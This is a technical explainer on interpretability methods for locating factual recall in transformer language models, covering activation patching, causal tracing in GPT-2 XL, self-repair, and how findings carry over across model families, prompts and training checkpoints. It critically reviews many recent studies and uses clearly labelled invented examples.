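Patching finds only the parts that handle the difference between the two prompts. The Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts both have a country as the answer, so a head that raises every country's logit writes much the same output in both runs, and swapping that output has little effect. The analyst could find that head by keeping the Eiffel Tower in the prompt and changing "country" to "city", so that the two answers are "France" and "Paris".

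A small change of wording can hide important heads. Zhang and Nanda tested this on the sentences about John and Mary. Earlier work had identified three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output in these sentences. Patching found at most one of the three when they altered the repeated name, but almost every version of the method found all three when they altered the first two names instead.

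Some researchers use random noise instead of a second prompt. They add it to the embeddings of the subject's tokens so the model can no longer recognise the subject. This needs no matched pair, but it gives the model inputs unlike any in its training. On normal sentences, the three name-copying heads put 58% of their attention on the right name. With noise on the repeated name, they put 26% on the right name and 21% on the wrong one. With a swapped name, they attended as usual to the name that was now correct. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words wherever a suitable pair exists.

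### Restoring a state and inserting one

The procedure above restores a clean state in an altered run, which tests whether that state is sufficient to bring the answer back. The reverse experiment inserts an altered state in the clean run, which tests whether the clean state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two can give opposite results. Suppose two heads bring information about the tower to the final "of":

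| Patch | The model needs both heads | Either head is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Restore one head's clean output in the Colosseum run | "France" does not recover | "France" recovers |
| Insert one head's altered output in the Eiffel Tower run | "France" loses its lead | "France" keeps its lead |

An analyst who only restored states would miss both heads in the first case, and one who only inserted them would miss both in the second, so both experiments are worth running on every part that might matter.

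In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) used prompts that Qwen2.5-1.5B sometimes completed correctly and sometimes incorrectly. Inserting a state from a wrong completion into a correct completion of the same prompt made the result wrong in up to 87.5% of trials. Inserting a state from a correct completion into a wrong one corrected the result in at most 33.3% of trials, compared with 12.5% when the state came from a correct completion of a different prompt.

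The size of this asymmetry is uncertain. Each figure comes from 24 trials at the best of 28 layers, and the control patches tested only correction, not corruption. Without a patch, only 10.4% of new attempts at these prompts were correct, so many of the corrupted completions might have been wrong anyway. Akarlar also patched at the first generated token, where the two completions had already begun to differ, so the figures do not measure the effect of patching at the prompt's last position.

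### Whole states and single outputs

An analyst can patch the whole residual stream at a position, x(l), or only one term of it, such as the attention output a(l), and the two results mean different things.

The whole state after layer l contains everything that layers 1 to l have written at that position, so restoring it at the final "of" restores all of that work at once. At layer 0 the patch recovers nothing, because both prompts end in the same word. The output step uses only the state at this position after the last layer, so patching there recovers 100%, and a late patch is almost guaranteed to succeed.

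The two invented eight-layer models show what to look for. Assume that each layer writes the same amount for "Italy" in the Colosseum run as it writes for "France" in the Eiffel Tower run, whatever is already in the state. The recovered shares are then:

| State restored at "of" after layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step (invented) | 0% | 2% | 4% | 6% | 10% | 90% | 96% | 100% |
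| Ramp (invented) | 12% | 24% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 76% | 88% | 100% |

Both rows peak at layer 8, which has no special role in either model. The informative difference is the first row's rise of 80 percentage points at layer 6, because patches fail before that layer and work after it.

In this simple case, the recovered shares are the logit-lens curves divided by 5.0. In a real model, the two can differ because the model's later layers process the patched state. For example, if layer 3 stores "France" in a format the logit lens cannot decode, the patching curve can rise at layer 3, before the lens curve does.

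Restoring all of the subject's tokens at successive layers is also useful. This recovers 100% at layer 0, where it turns the altered prompt back into the clean one, and 0% after the last layer, because the model no longer uses those positions. If attention moves the answer from the subject to "of" at layer 6, this curve should fall at about the layer where the curve for "of" rises. If it falls much earlier, the information was probably held at the relation's tokens for some layers before it reached "of".

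Restoring a single attention output tests one layer's contribution. Layer 6's attention contributed 3.4 of the final lead, so restoring only that output would change D from −5.0 to 1.8 and recover 68%, if later layers' outputs stayed the same. This score does not accumulate from layer to layer, so its peak is meaningful. But, like direct logit attribution, it counts facts that the heads only copied from "Tower" as the attention layer's contribution.

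### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) made patching a standard tool for studying facts in language models. Its version of patching is called causal tracing. Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual statements, added noise to the embeddings of each statement's subject, and then restored one hidden state at a time to its value without the noise. The noise lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average.

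Restoring states worked best at two sites. One was the last position in the final layers. Meng and colleagues called this unsurprising, and it happens because a whole state includes what all the earlier layers contributed. The other was the subject's last token in the middle layers, where restoring only the state after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. At this token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last position.

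A further test supported the role of the MLP layers. Meng and colleagues restored a state at the subject but held the later MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring states from the lowest layers then lost its effect, while the effect of restoring states from higher layers hardly changed. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values did not produce a similar pattern. They proposed that middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject and that attention later copies these facts to the last position. Geva and colleagues developed this idea into the three-step account given earlier.

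Later work weakened the evidence for a narrow site in the middle MLP layers. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the calculation and found that the pattern was less stable and that many individual facts did not show the two distinct sites. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak depends on how the prompt is altered. When they added noise to the subject, restoring MLP outputs at its last token gave a clear peak around layer 16. When they swapped the subject for a similar one, the peak was between a half and a fifth as high and hardly stood out.

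The peak also depends on patching several layers together, as Meng and colleagues did for MLP outputs. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window of neighbouring MLP layers with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. The window's peak effect was 1.40 times the sum for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Even the best middle layer had a fairly weak effect when restored alone. The MLP layers at the subject may still do what Meng and colleagues proposed, but these results suggest that several of them work together.

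### When later layers make up for a missing part

In the invented model, layer 6's attention contributed 3.4 of the final lead of 5.0. The analyst can remove this contribution by replacing the attention output at the last position with its average over prompts about many countries, which favours neither "France" nor "Italy". If the other layers' contributions stayed the same, the lead would fall to 1.6. Suppose that it falls only to 2.9 because layers 7 and 8, which added 0.5 in the normal run, now add 1.8, making up 1.3 of the missing 3.4, or 38%.

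When one part of a model is disabled, other parts can compensate, which is called self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda cite two early studies of it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small on the sentences about John and Mary, and found that backup heads took over when they disabled a head that copies the right name. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that later parts compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution.

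Self-repair makes important parts look less important. At a repair rate of 70%, removing layer 6's attention would lower the lead from 5.0 to only about 4.0. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the remaining 30% of a large effect is usually still visible. But removing a head that contributes 0.5 would lower the lead by only 0.15, which is easy to overlook. A small effect from removing a head is therefore weak evidence that the head does little in a normal run.

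The analyst can measure the repair by removing the part in two separate runs. In the first, every later part keeps its output from the normal run, so only the direct contribution disappears and the lead falls to 1.6. In the second, the later parts recompute their outputs and the lead is 2.9. The difference of 1.3 is the repair, and comparing the later parts' contributions in the two runs shows which parts produced it. The final divisor should stay fixed in both runs so that the analyst does not mistake rescaling for repair.

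The first of these runs is a simple form of path patching, which limits a patch to chosen routes between parts. Path patching can also distinguish two cases that look alike in ordinary patching. Head A might affect the output only through a later head B, or it might write to the output directly while B strengthens or weakens what A wrote. Blocking every route through B removes A's effect in the first case but leaves A's direct effect in the second.

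Because one part can compensate for another, the analyst also needs to test the suspected parts as a group. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend replacing the outputs of all the other parts with their outputs on altered prompts. If "France" keeps most of its lead, the group is enough to produce the preference, though a smaller group might be too. Recovering 80% of the lead with 1% of the model's parts is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10% of them.

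A high recovered share can still mislead if some heads oppose the answer. Suppose the supporting heads contribute 8.0 and the opposing heads contribute −3.0, for a lead of 5.0. A group of only supporting heads that contributes 5.0 would appear to recover the whole lead, even though it leaves out more than a third of the support.

### Evidence for a sharp transition

The clearest recent patching curves come from facts that have changed. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied such facts using questions about who holds a position, such as the head of a company or government. They found between 101 and 596 cases per model in which the model preferred the previous holder when asked "Who is" but the newer one when the question began with "As of" and a date.

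For each case, they saved the whole state at the last token of the dated question and inserted it into the undated question, one layer at a time. They counted how often the model then preferred the newer name. In all four models, this rate was near zero in roughly the first 60% of layers and then rose sharply to a plateau, which they defined as the neighbouring layers within 5 percentage points of the peak.

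| Model | Layers, numbered from 0 | Plateau | Peak layer | Preference changed at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0–27 | 22–27 (6 layers) | 23 | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0–27 | 22–27 (6 layers) | 23 | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 0–31 | 18–31 (14 layers) | 30 | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–31 | 23–31 (9 layers) | 31 | 82% |

Every plateau continues to the last layer, as expected with a cumulative patch. The start of the plateau is more informative than the peak, which in Llama is the last layer. Mistral's plateau begins 58% of the way through the network, compared with 81% in Qwen, so Mistral changes earlier by this measure. Hossain and colleagues describe Mistral as changing slightly later than the two Qwen models, which is true of the peaks.

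The researchers also suggest that Mistral's long plateau means the work is spread over the upper half of the network. A simpler explanation is that the last position already holds the information needed for the answer by layer 18, and the later layers preserve it. A plateau's length shows the range of layers where a patch works, which doesn't tell us how many layers contribute to the answer.

Even patching the last layer left some preferences unchanged, although the model always preferred the newer name when given the dated question. This is probably because most names have several tokens and the score averages over all of them, while a patch at the prompt's last token directly changes the prediction of only the first.

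A second experiment shows that a failed early patch doesn't rule out other early interventions. Hossain and colleagues averaged the change that the date caused at the peak layer, then added a multiple of this vector to the undated question's state. On held-out questions, adding it at the peak layer produced the newer name in 32%–54% of cases. Adding it at layer 2 or 3, where patches had almost no effect, did so in 36%–67%. This seems to conflict with Rana's finding that moving a state towards the right answer's average fails before the jump. But the vector came from a late layer, where states are usually much larger, so it may have overwhelmed the early state. The researchers tested random vectors of the same length only at the peak layer, where they changed the preference in 18%–31% of cases. Without the same control at layers 2 and 3, the early result is hard to interpret.

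In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) patched between two versions of a model instead of two prompts. They trained Qwen2.5 models further on false statements, then inserted last-position states from the original model. This restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases, with the best results in the upper layers. The researchers take this as evidence that the upper layers are the main site of the false answers. The location of the best results is weak support for this conclusion, because a late state from the original model already contains that model's preference.

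### A result near zero

Marín (2026) reports a very different result in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*. Marín added either a correct or an incorrect one-token answer to each of 300 questions on finance, medicine and transport, then copied the state at the added token from the correct run into the incorrect run, one layer at a time. In LLaMA-2 13B, the average recovery of the correct token's logit was close to zero at every depth, with a standard deviation of about 1. In Mistral-7B, it was 16%–23%, with a similar standard deviation.

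Marín concludes that no single layer accounts for the difference, and that the processing may be spread over many layers or happen somewhere the method cannot detect. A fault in the patching is at least as likely. If the two runs differ only in the added token, the states before it are identical in both runs, because the causal mask stops earlier positions from attending to later ones. Replacing the whole state at the added token should then reproduce the correct run and recover 100% of the difference at every layer, including the first.

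Only the third model, StableLM-2 1.6B, came close to this, with average recovery near or above 100% at every depth. Marín excluded it, arguing that a patch at the first layer should not restore the answer, and attributed the result to misaligned layers in the code. But a patch at the first layer should restore the answer in this design, although recovery above 100% does suggest an error.

Some of the study's sample answers are whole sentences. With those answers, the runs would differ at several positions, and early patches could fail. But this would not explain the near-zero recovery in the last layers, where few steps remain between the patch and the output.

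The experiment also measures the model too late to show how a preference forms. The last position in the input is the answer, so the state there predicts the word after the answer. Part of the measured preference may be a tendency to repeat the last word of the input. Marín acknowledges that the model may be conforming to the added token, and proposes a control with an unrelated word. For these reasons, the near-zero result is not good evidence against a sharp transition before the answer.

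### Many layers at the subject, fewer at the transfer

The redundancy that Hochman and colleagues found is better evidence of distributed work, but it concerns the subject's position. Their method looks for a short series of layers that can retrieve the fact. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the procedure is:

1. Run the same prompt about Bill Gates and save the states at the name.
2. In the Merkel prompt, pass the name's embedding directly to a later layer, and give the skipped layers the Gates states. If the model still answers "German", it did not need the skipped layers.
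3. Make each jump as long as possible, then repeat from the layer just reached until the fact is complete.

The resulting paths had 5.9 steps on average in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 in Qwen3 8B, counting the embedding as one. In Llama, 33% of the paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 79% in Qwen. The second, deeper paths mentioned earlier ended at layer 13.9 on average in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen. In about a third of cases, the start of the first path also worked with the end of the second.

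The search takes the longest jump each time and does not try every combination, so there are probably more paths than it finds. The depth of the second paths is less certain because it depends partly on the intervention. They ended about three to four layers later when the researchers gave the skipped layers an earlier state of the same subject instead of another subject's state.

The state at the last position can change sharply even when the layers at the subject are redundant. Several layers can build up the state at "Tower", and others can replace them, before attention copies the result to "of" within a few layers. Patching a single MLP layer at "Tower" may then have little effect, while patching the whole state at "of" starts to work abruptly after the transfer. Hochman and colleagues' results fit this order. In Llama, replacing the subject's state with another subject's after the path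 had finished changed the answer in 99.5% of cases, so later layers still had to read the subject's state.

The transfer may also involve several parts. Hossain and colleagues patched whole states and did not separate attention from MLP layers, so the sharp rise in their curve could come from one head, a dozen heads, or heads and MLP layers together. Their patch could have carried the date, the newer name, or both. Telling these possibilities apart requires patching individual outputs in the layers where the curve rises.

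## Checking the result on other models and prompts

A layer or head that passes the patching tests has passed them in only one model and on one set of prompts, and other models may behave differently. Rana found the jump between 47% and 71% of the way through the layers in four models, so the layer found in one would be a poor guess for another.

Model size does not reliably predict the depth either. Aravindan and Kejriwal noticed that the larger of their four models tended to settle multiple-choice answers earlier, from 56% of depth in the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 80% in the 2-billion-parameter Granite. But the models come from different families, and Rana found the jump at 62% of depth in both Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-1B.

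### Model families

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of model families. They repeated causal tracing on 17 GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, using CounterFact prompts that the models completed correctly. The comparison concerns the subject's last token, where MLP layers contribute most to recalling the fact in GPT-2 XL. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at this token did most to bring the answer back. In Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, which peaked at layer 4 in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers conclude that Qwen models rely more on attention than on MLP layers to recall facts.

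Their second test supports the opposite conclusion. They restored the whole state at the subject but held either the attention or the MLP outputs at their noisy values in the layers that had seemed most important. The table shows how much of the restored effect this removed.

| Model | Attention held at noisy values | MLP held at noisy values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
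| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

Choe and colleagues suggest that information can take other routes when one attention layer is blocked, and they put more weight on a third test, in which they switched off the attention or MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at the subject's last token. Switching off early attention in Qwen2.5-1.5B sharply reduced how many of the model's top 50 words were related to the subject. However, this test does not check whether the model still gives the right answer.

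The three results are compatible if early attention assembles the name and the MLP layers then retrieve facts about it. Restoring the attention output would help because it gives the MLP layers the assembled name, but the MLP layers would still be needed to retrieve the facts. Choe and colleagues say one possible cause of the difference between model families is how a model splits names into tokens, but they regard the question as open.

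A model's family name is only a rough guide. GPT-2 Large also showed a strong early attention effect, and so did Llama-3.2-3B in the third test. DeepSeek's distilled models, which are Qwen and Llama models with further training, resembled the models they were built from, so it helps to look up such a model's base model first. Choe and colleagues focused on the subject's last token, so their analysis leaves open whether the transfer to the final "of" also differs between families.

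#### A method that depends on the shape of the curve

DoLa, a method for making a model's answers more factual, relies on the assumption that correct answers gain probability through the later layers. For each word it generates, it picks the earlier layer P whose predictions differ most from the final ones. It then scores every reasonably likely word w by

score(w) = log [p_L(w) / p_P(w)]

where p_L and p_P are the probabilities after the last layer and after layer P. The score for "France" minus the score for "Italy" equals D(L) − D(P), so DoLa subtracts the early lead from the final one. If layer P has no preference between the two countries, their order does not change. DoLa can correct a wrong final preference for "Italy" only if layer P favoured "Italy" even more strongly.

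The original study tested DoLa only on the first generation of Llama models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ten models from seven families, with settings tuned for each. On TruthfulQA questions with one correct option, accuracy rose from 26% to 32% in Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia 6.9B. None of the other eight models improved, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%.

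The logit lens suggested a reason. The correct and incorrect answers both had very low probabilities until they began to rise at the same layer, so an early layer provided little to subtract. The shapes of the curves also varied between models. Average probabilities exaggerate sudden changes, so these curves are weak evidence about when a model comes to prefer "France" to "Italy". The accuracy figures do not depend on the lens, and they show that a method based on one model family's curves can fail on another family.

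### Stock phrases, guesses and answers in the name

Within one model, the layer also depends on what kind of text the prompt is. Causal tracing in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL gives these approximate layers for the transfer of information to the last position:

| Prompt | Example | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment that isn't ordinary English | ".co.", continued by "uk" | 7–13 |
| Stock English phrase | "From Wikipedia, the free", continued by "encyclopedia" | 15–22 |
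| Fact | "The capital city of Wales is called", continued by "Cardiff" | 25–35 |

The figures come from only about 40 prompts. The factual prompts also had more words between the subject and the end, though this seemed to matter little. They were harder for the model too, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a set that mixed stock phrases with facts would make the transfer look spread over more than half the network, even if it were sudden for each prompt.

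The words "Eiffel Tower" and "France" may appear together so often in a large model's training data that the model completes the prompt like a stock phrase. Comparing it with a prompt about an obscure French landmark would test this. A model can also guess a person's country of birth from the name, which invented names of the same kind would help to check. If the model prefers "Sweden" just as strongly for a made-up person with a Swedish-sounding name, the curve for the real person may also reflect a guess from the name.

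In some prompts, the subject contains the answer. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) grouped 10,000 CounterFact-derived prompts by topic. More than half were about vehicles or about computers and electronics, and nearly all of these asked which company made a product. Most of the product names began with the company's name, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". An attention head that only copies "Honda" from the subject would seem to recall a fact. In GPT-2 small, the correct answer was prominent at the subject's position for vehicles but not for arts and entertainment. An analyst should remove such prompts before averaging.

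A head may also be active for only one group of relations. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, head 8 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small passed the country's name to the last position on prompts about capitals but was inactive on other tasks.

### When the prompt states a different answer

People often give a model a document along with a question, and the document may contradict what the model learned in training. The last position can then receive two candidate answers, one remembered and one copied from the text. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied this with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small preferred the copied answer (here "Google") to the remembered one ("Apple") in 96% of 10,000 prompts.

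Direct logit attribution showed that layers 0–4 of the 12 contributed almost nothing to this preference. From layer 5 onwards, attention layers contributed more than MLP layers. Several heads strongly favoured the stated word, including heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 and heads 0 and 10 in layer 10. Head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 favoured the remembered word, and together supplied about 70% of all head contributions towards it.

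These two heads attended to "Google" and lowered its logit, which is the copy suppression described earlier. They did not raise the logit of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, the share of remembered answers fell from 4.1% to 0.7%. When they instead multiplied the two heads' attention from the last position to the stated word by 5, the share rose to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia 6.9B raised the share from 30% to 50%.

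The experiment shows that a few attention weights can determine which answer the model prefers, but not where the model recalls the fact. The two heads only lower the logit for "Google", so "Apple" must come from elsewhere in the model. Their effect would look like recall of "Apple" in a plot of the "Apple" logit minus the "Google" logit, unless the analyst also plotted the two logits separately.

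#### How well the result carries over

Dotsinski and colleagues reran the study and found a flaw in its prompts. Without the false statement, GPT-2 small ranked the correct word first on only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, although the original study had meant to include only facts that the model knew. The main results held in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B after they fixed this. The effect of changing the two heads' attention nevertheless depended on details of the prompt:

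- **The opening word.** After the change, GPT-2 small gave the remembered answer in 50% of cases when the prompt began with "Validate", but in only 31% when it began with "Review".
- **The form of the question.** Replacing the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", raised remembered answers from 5% to 50% without any change to the heads, though the two sets of prompts were not identical.
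- **Both changes together.** The reported share is 94%, but this leaves out the third of prompts on which the model now gave neither word. Counting them, the share is 64%.
- **The topic.** The change made the remembered answer more common than the stated one only for vehicles, computers and the internet, where many subjects contain the answer.

The intervention worked much less well in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers found one head that strongly favoured the stated word and only a diffuse set that favoured the remembered one. Switching off the single head, or strengthening two from the diffuse set, raised the share of remembered answers only from 15% to 22%. Either the mechanism is more spread out in this model, or the logit lens, which they used to choose the heads, missed the important ones. About half of each word's logit appeared only in the last layer. Because both words gained, this does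 not show that the last layer determines which word the model prefers.

Earlier work had also found individual heads that favour either the remembered answer or the one stated in the prompt. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) selected one "memory head" and one "in-context head" and scaled their outputs up or down. They found it harder to promote the remembered answer than the stated one. According to later work cited in *Memory vs. Context?*, heads of these two kinds can switch roles when the conflict in the prompt changes slightly, so a head's label may not hold for other prompts.

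#### Layers that hold across families

Individual heads carry over poorly, but the rough depth of the competition carries over better. *Memory vs. Context?* applied the logit lens to 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, using 500 prompts per condition, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". In every family, the gap between the log-probabilities of the two competing cities (Warsaw and London in this example) became decisive only in the second half of the network. Hossain and colleagues' patches between older and newer remembered answers also began to work only in the upper layers.

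This result has the usual limits of the logit lens and of averages. "The second half" is also a wide range that would include both layers 17 and 31 of a 32-layer model.

The same study shows why an analyst should first run each prompt without the false statement. Even without it, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the tested book authors. If such a model repeats a false author from the prompt, it had no remembered answer to compete with the false one.

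Irrelevant text can change the outcome too. Inserting roughly 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the share of stated answers in Pythia 2.8B from 29% to 93%. In some Qwen3 models, it lowered the share by up to 28 percentage points.

### When examples override an answer

Researchers often put worked examples before a factual prompt to show the model what kind of answer they want. Liu (2026) found in *In-Context Fixation* that examples can also make a model answer wrongly. The models read short descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks", and had to label each one "dog" or "cat", which is a classification task rather than factual recall. When all eight examples had the label "cat", six models labelled at most 12% of the dog descriptions correctly, compared with 51%–86% when the examples were balanced.

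Liu used the logit lens to see where this happened in the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B. At layers 9–11, "dog" was ahead of "cat" for nearly 100% of the descriptions, whatever the examples. By layer 14, that share had fallen to 0% with the misleading examples; with the balanced ones, it ended at 49%. Liu concludes that the middle layers hold the correct answer and the upper layers override it.

A lens that favoured "dog" at layers 9–11 regardless of the text could also explain the readings there, because every description in the test was of a dog and such a lens would score nearly 100%. Using the same lens for both sets of examples does not control for this bias, contrary to Liu's argument, because a shared bias would produce the same agreement. The fall to 49% with balanced examples adds to the doubt, because those examples give the model little reason to abandon a correct answer. Running the lens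 on descriptions of cats would show whether it favours "dog" regardless of the text.

Patching gives better evidence about where the examples take effect. In Pythia-1B, Liu replaced the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 with those from a run that used the same description but correctly labelled examples. The probability of "dog" rose from 4.8% to 43.1%, almost the same as in the run that supplied the outputs. In Llama-3.2-1B, patching the best five layers together recovered 89% of the difference, but patching the best single layer recovered less than 7%. The replacement outputs may have brought in the label "dog" from the correctly labelled examples, so the experiment does not prove that the model had already found it.

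A single correct example just before the question raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same example placed first had no effect. If an analyst puts three examples about Italian landmarks before a question about the Eiffel Tower, a rise of "Italy" in the late layers may therefore have little to do with recall. The examples should have varied answers, and the analyst should repeat the measurement with the examples in a different order and with no examples.

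### Changes during training

Two versions of the same model can also differ. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) examined OLMo-7B, an open model with 1,024 attention heads, at 40 points in its training and again at the end. For each of 160 facts, they traced contributions back from the output and kept only those above a threshold. They then sorted the heads by whether each one contributed to text in general, to the names of subjects and answers, to the answers for one relation, or only to particular answers.

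The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423. General heads increased from 94 to 233, and heads that contributed only to particular answers from 11 to 99. The answer-specific heads were the least stable group. At the last snapshot, their overlap with the same group in the finished model was only 0.2, measured as the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one. Two groups of 99 heads with that overlap would share 33.

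Hakimi and colleagues describe this snapshot as the one just before the final model, but it was taken after 838 billion of about 2.7 trillion training tokens. The low overlap therefore reflects changes over about the last two-thirds of training and does not show that heads change roles quickly at the end. Some of the turnover may also come from heads whose contributions are close to the threshold. Heads in layers 10–18 changed roles less often than heads in earlier and later layers.

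MLP layers seemed steadier, but each counted as a single unit, so changes among its thousands of neurons would not show up. The timing of learning also depended on the type of fact. Accuracy first reached 80% after about 100 billion tokens for a group of mostly place-related facts, and after about 290 billion for facts whose answer was a person's name. A partly trained model may therefore have a clear jump for countries but none for authors it hasn't learned yet.

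The layers involved can also keep changing until late in training. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) tested ten checkpoints of a later model, OLMo-2-7B, on questions about facts stated in the prompt. Early in training, the model already organised the questions by the order in which the prompt mentioned the people, but the pattern across layers did not settle until late.

Light further training seems to change less. Aravindan and Kejriwal trained Llama and Qwen on 8,000–10,000 additional multiple-choice questions from each set, and the hard decision layer stayed the same except in the Llama case described earlier. This result is reassuring for light training on similar questions, but it is not evidence about full instruction training.

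### Testing whether a location carries over

The most direct check is to make a prediction before looking at new data. Suppose an analyst finds the jump at layer 17 of a 32-layer model, using prompts about the countries of landmarks. The test could then run as follows:

1. Fix the prediction in advance, for example that the largest rise will come at layers 16–18.
2. Collect new prompts of several kinds: other landmarks, other wordings, other relations and less famous subjects. Keep the kinds separate.
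3. Count the share of prompts in each group whose largest rise falls in the predicted layers.
4. Patch the heads found earlier, all together, and compare the effect with that of equally many randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

We compare the share of prompts that fall in the predicted range with the share expected by chance. Three layers are 9% of the network, but most large rises come in the second half, where three layers are 19%, so 19% is the better baseline. If 70% of new landmark prompts and 22% of sports prompts fall in the range, the predicted location holds for landmarks, but the sports result is about what chance would produce.

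In a different model, the analyst can use relative depth as a first guess, so layer 17 of 32 corresponds to about layer 15 of 28. But the analyst has to search for the heads again, because head numbers are arbitrary and head 7 in layer 10 of one model has no special connection to head 7 in layer 10 of another.
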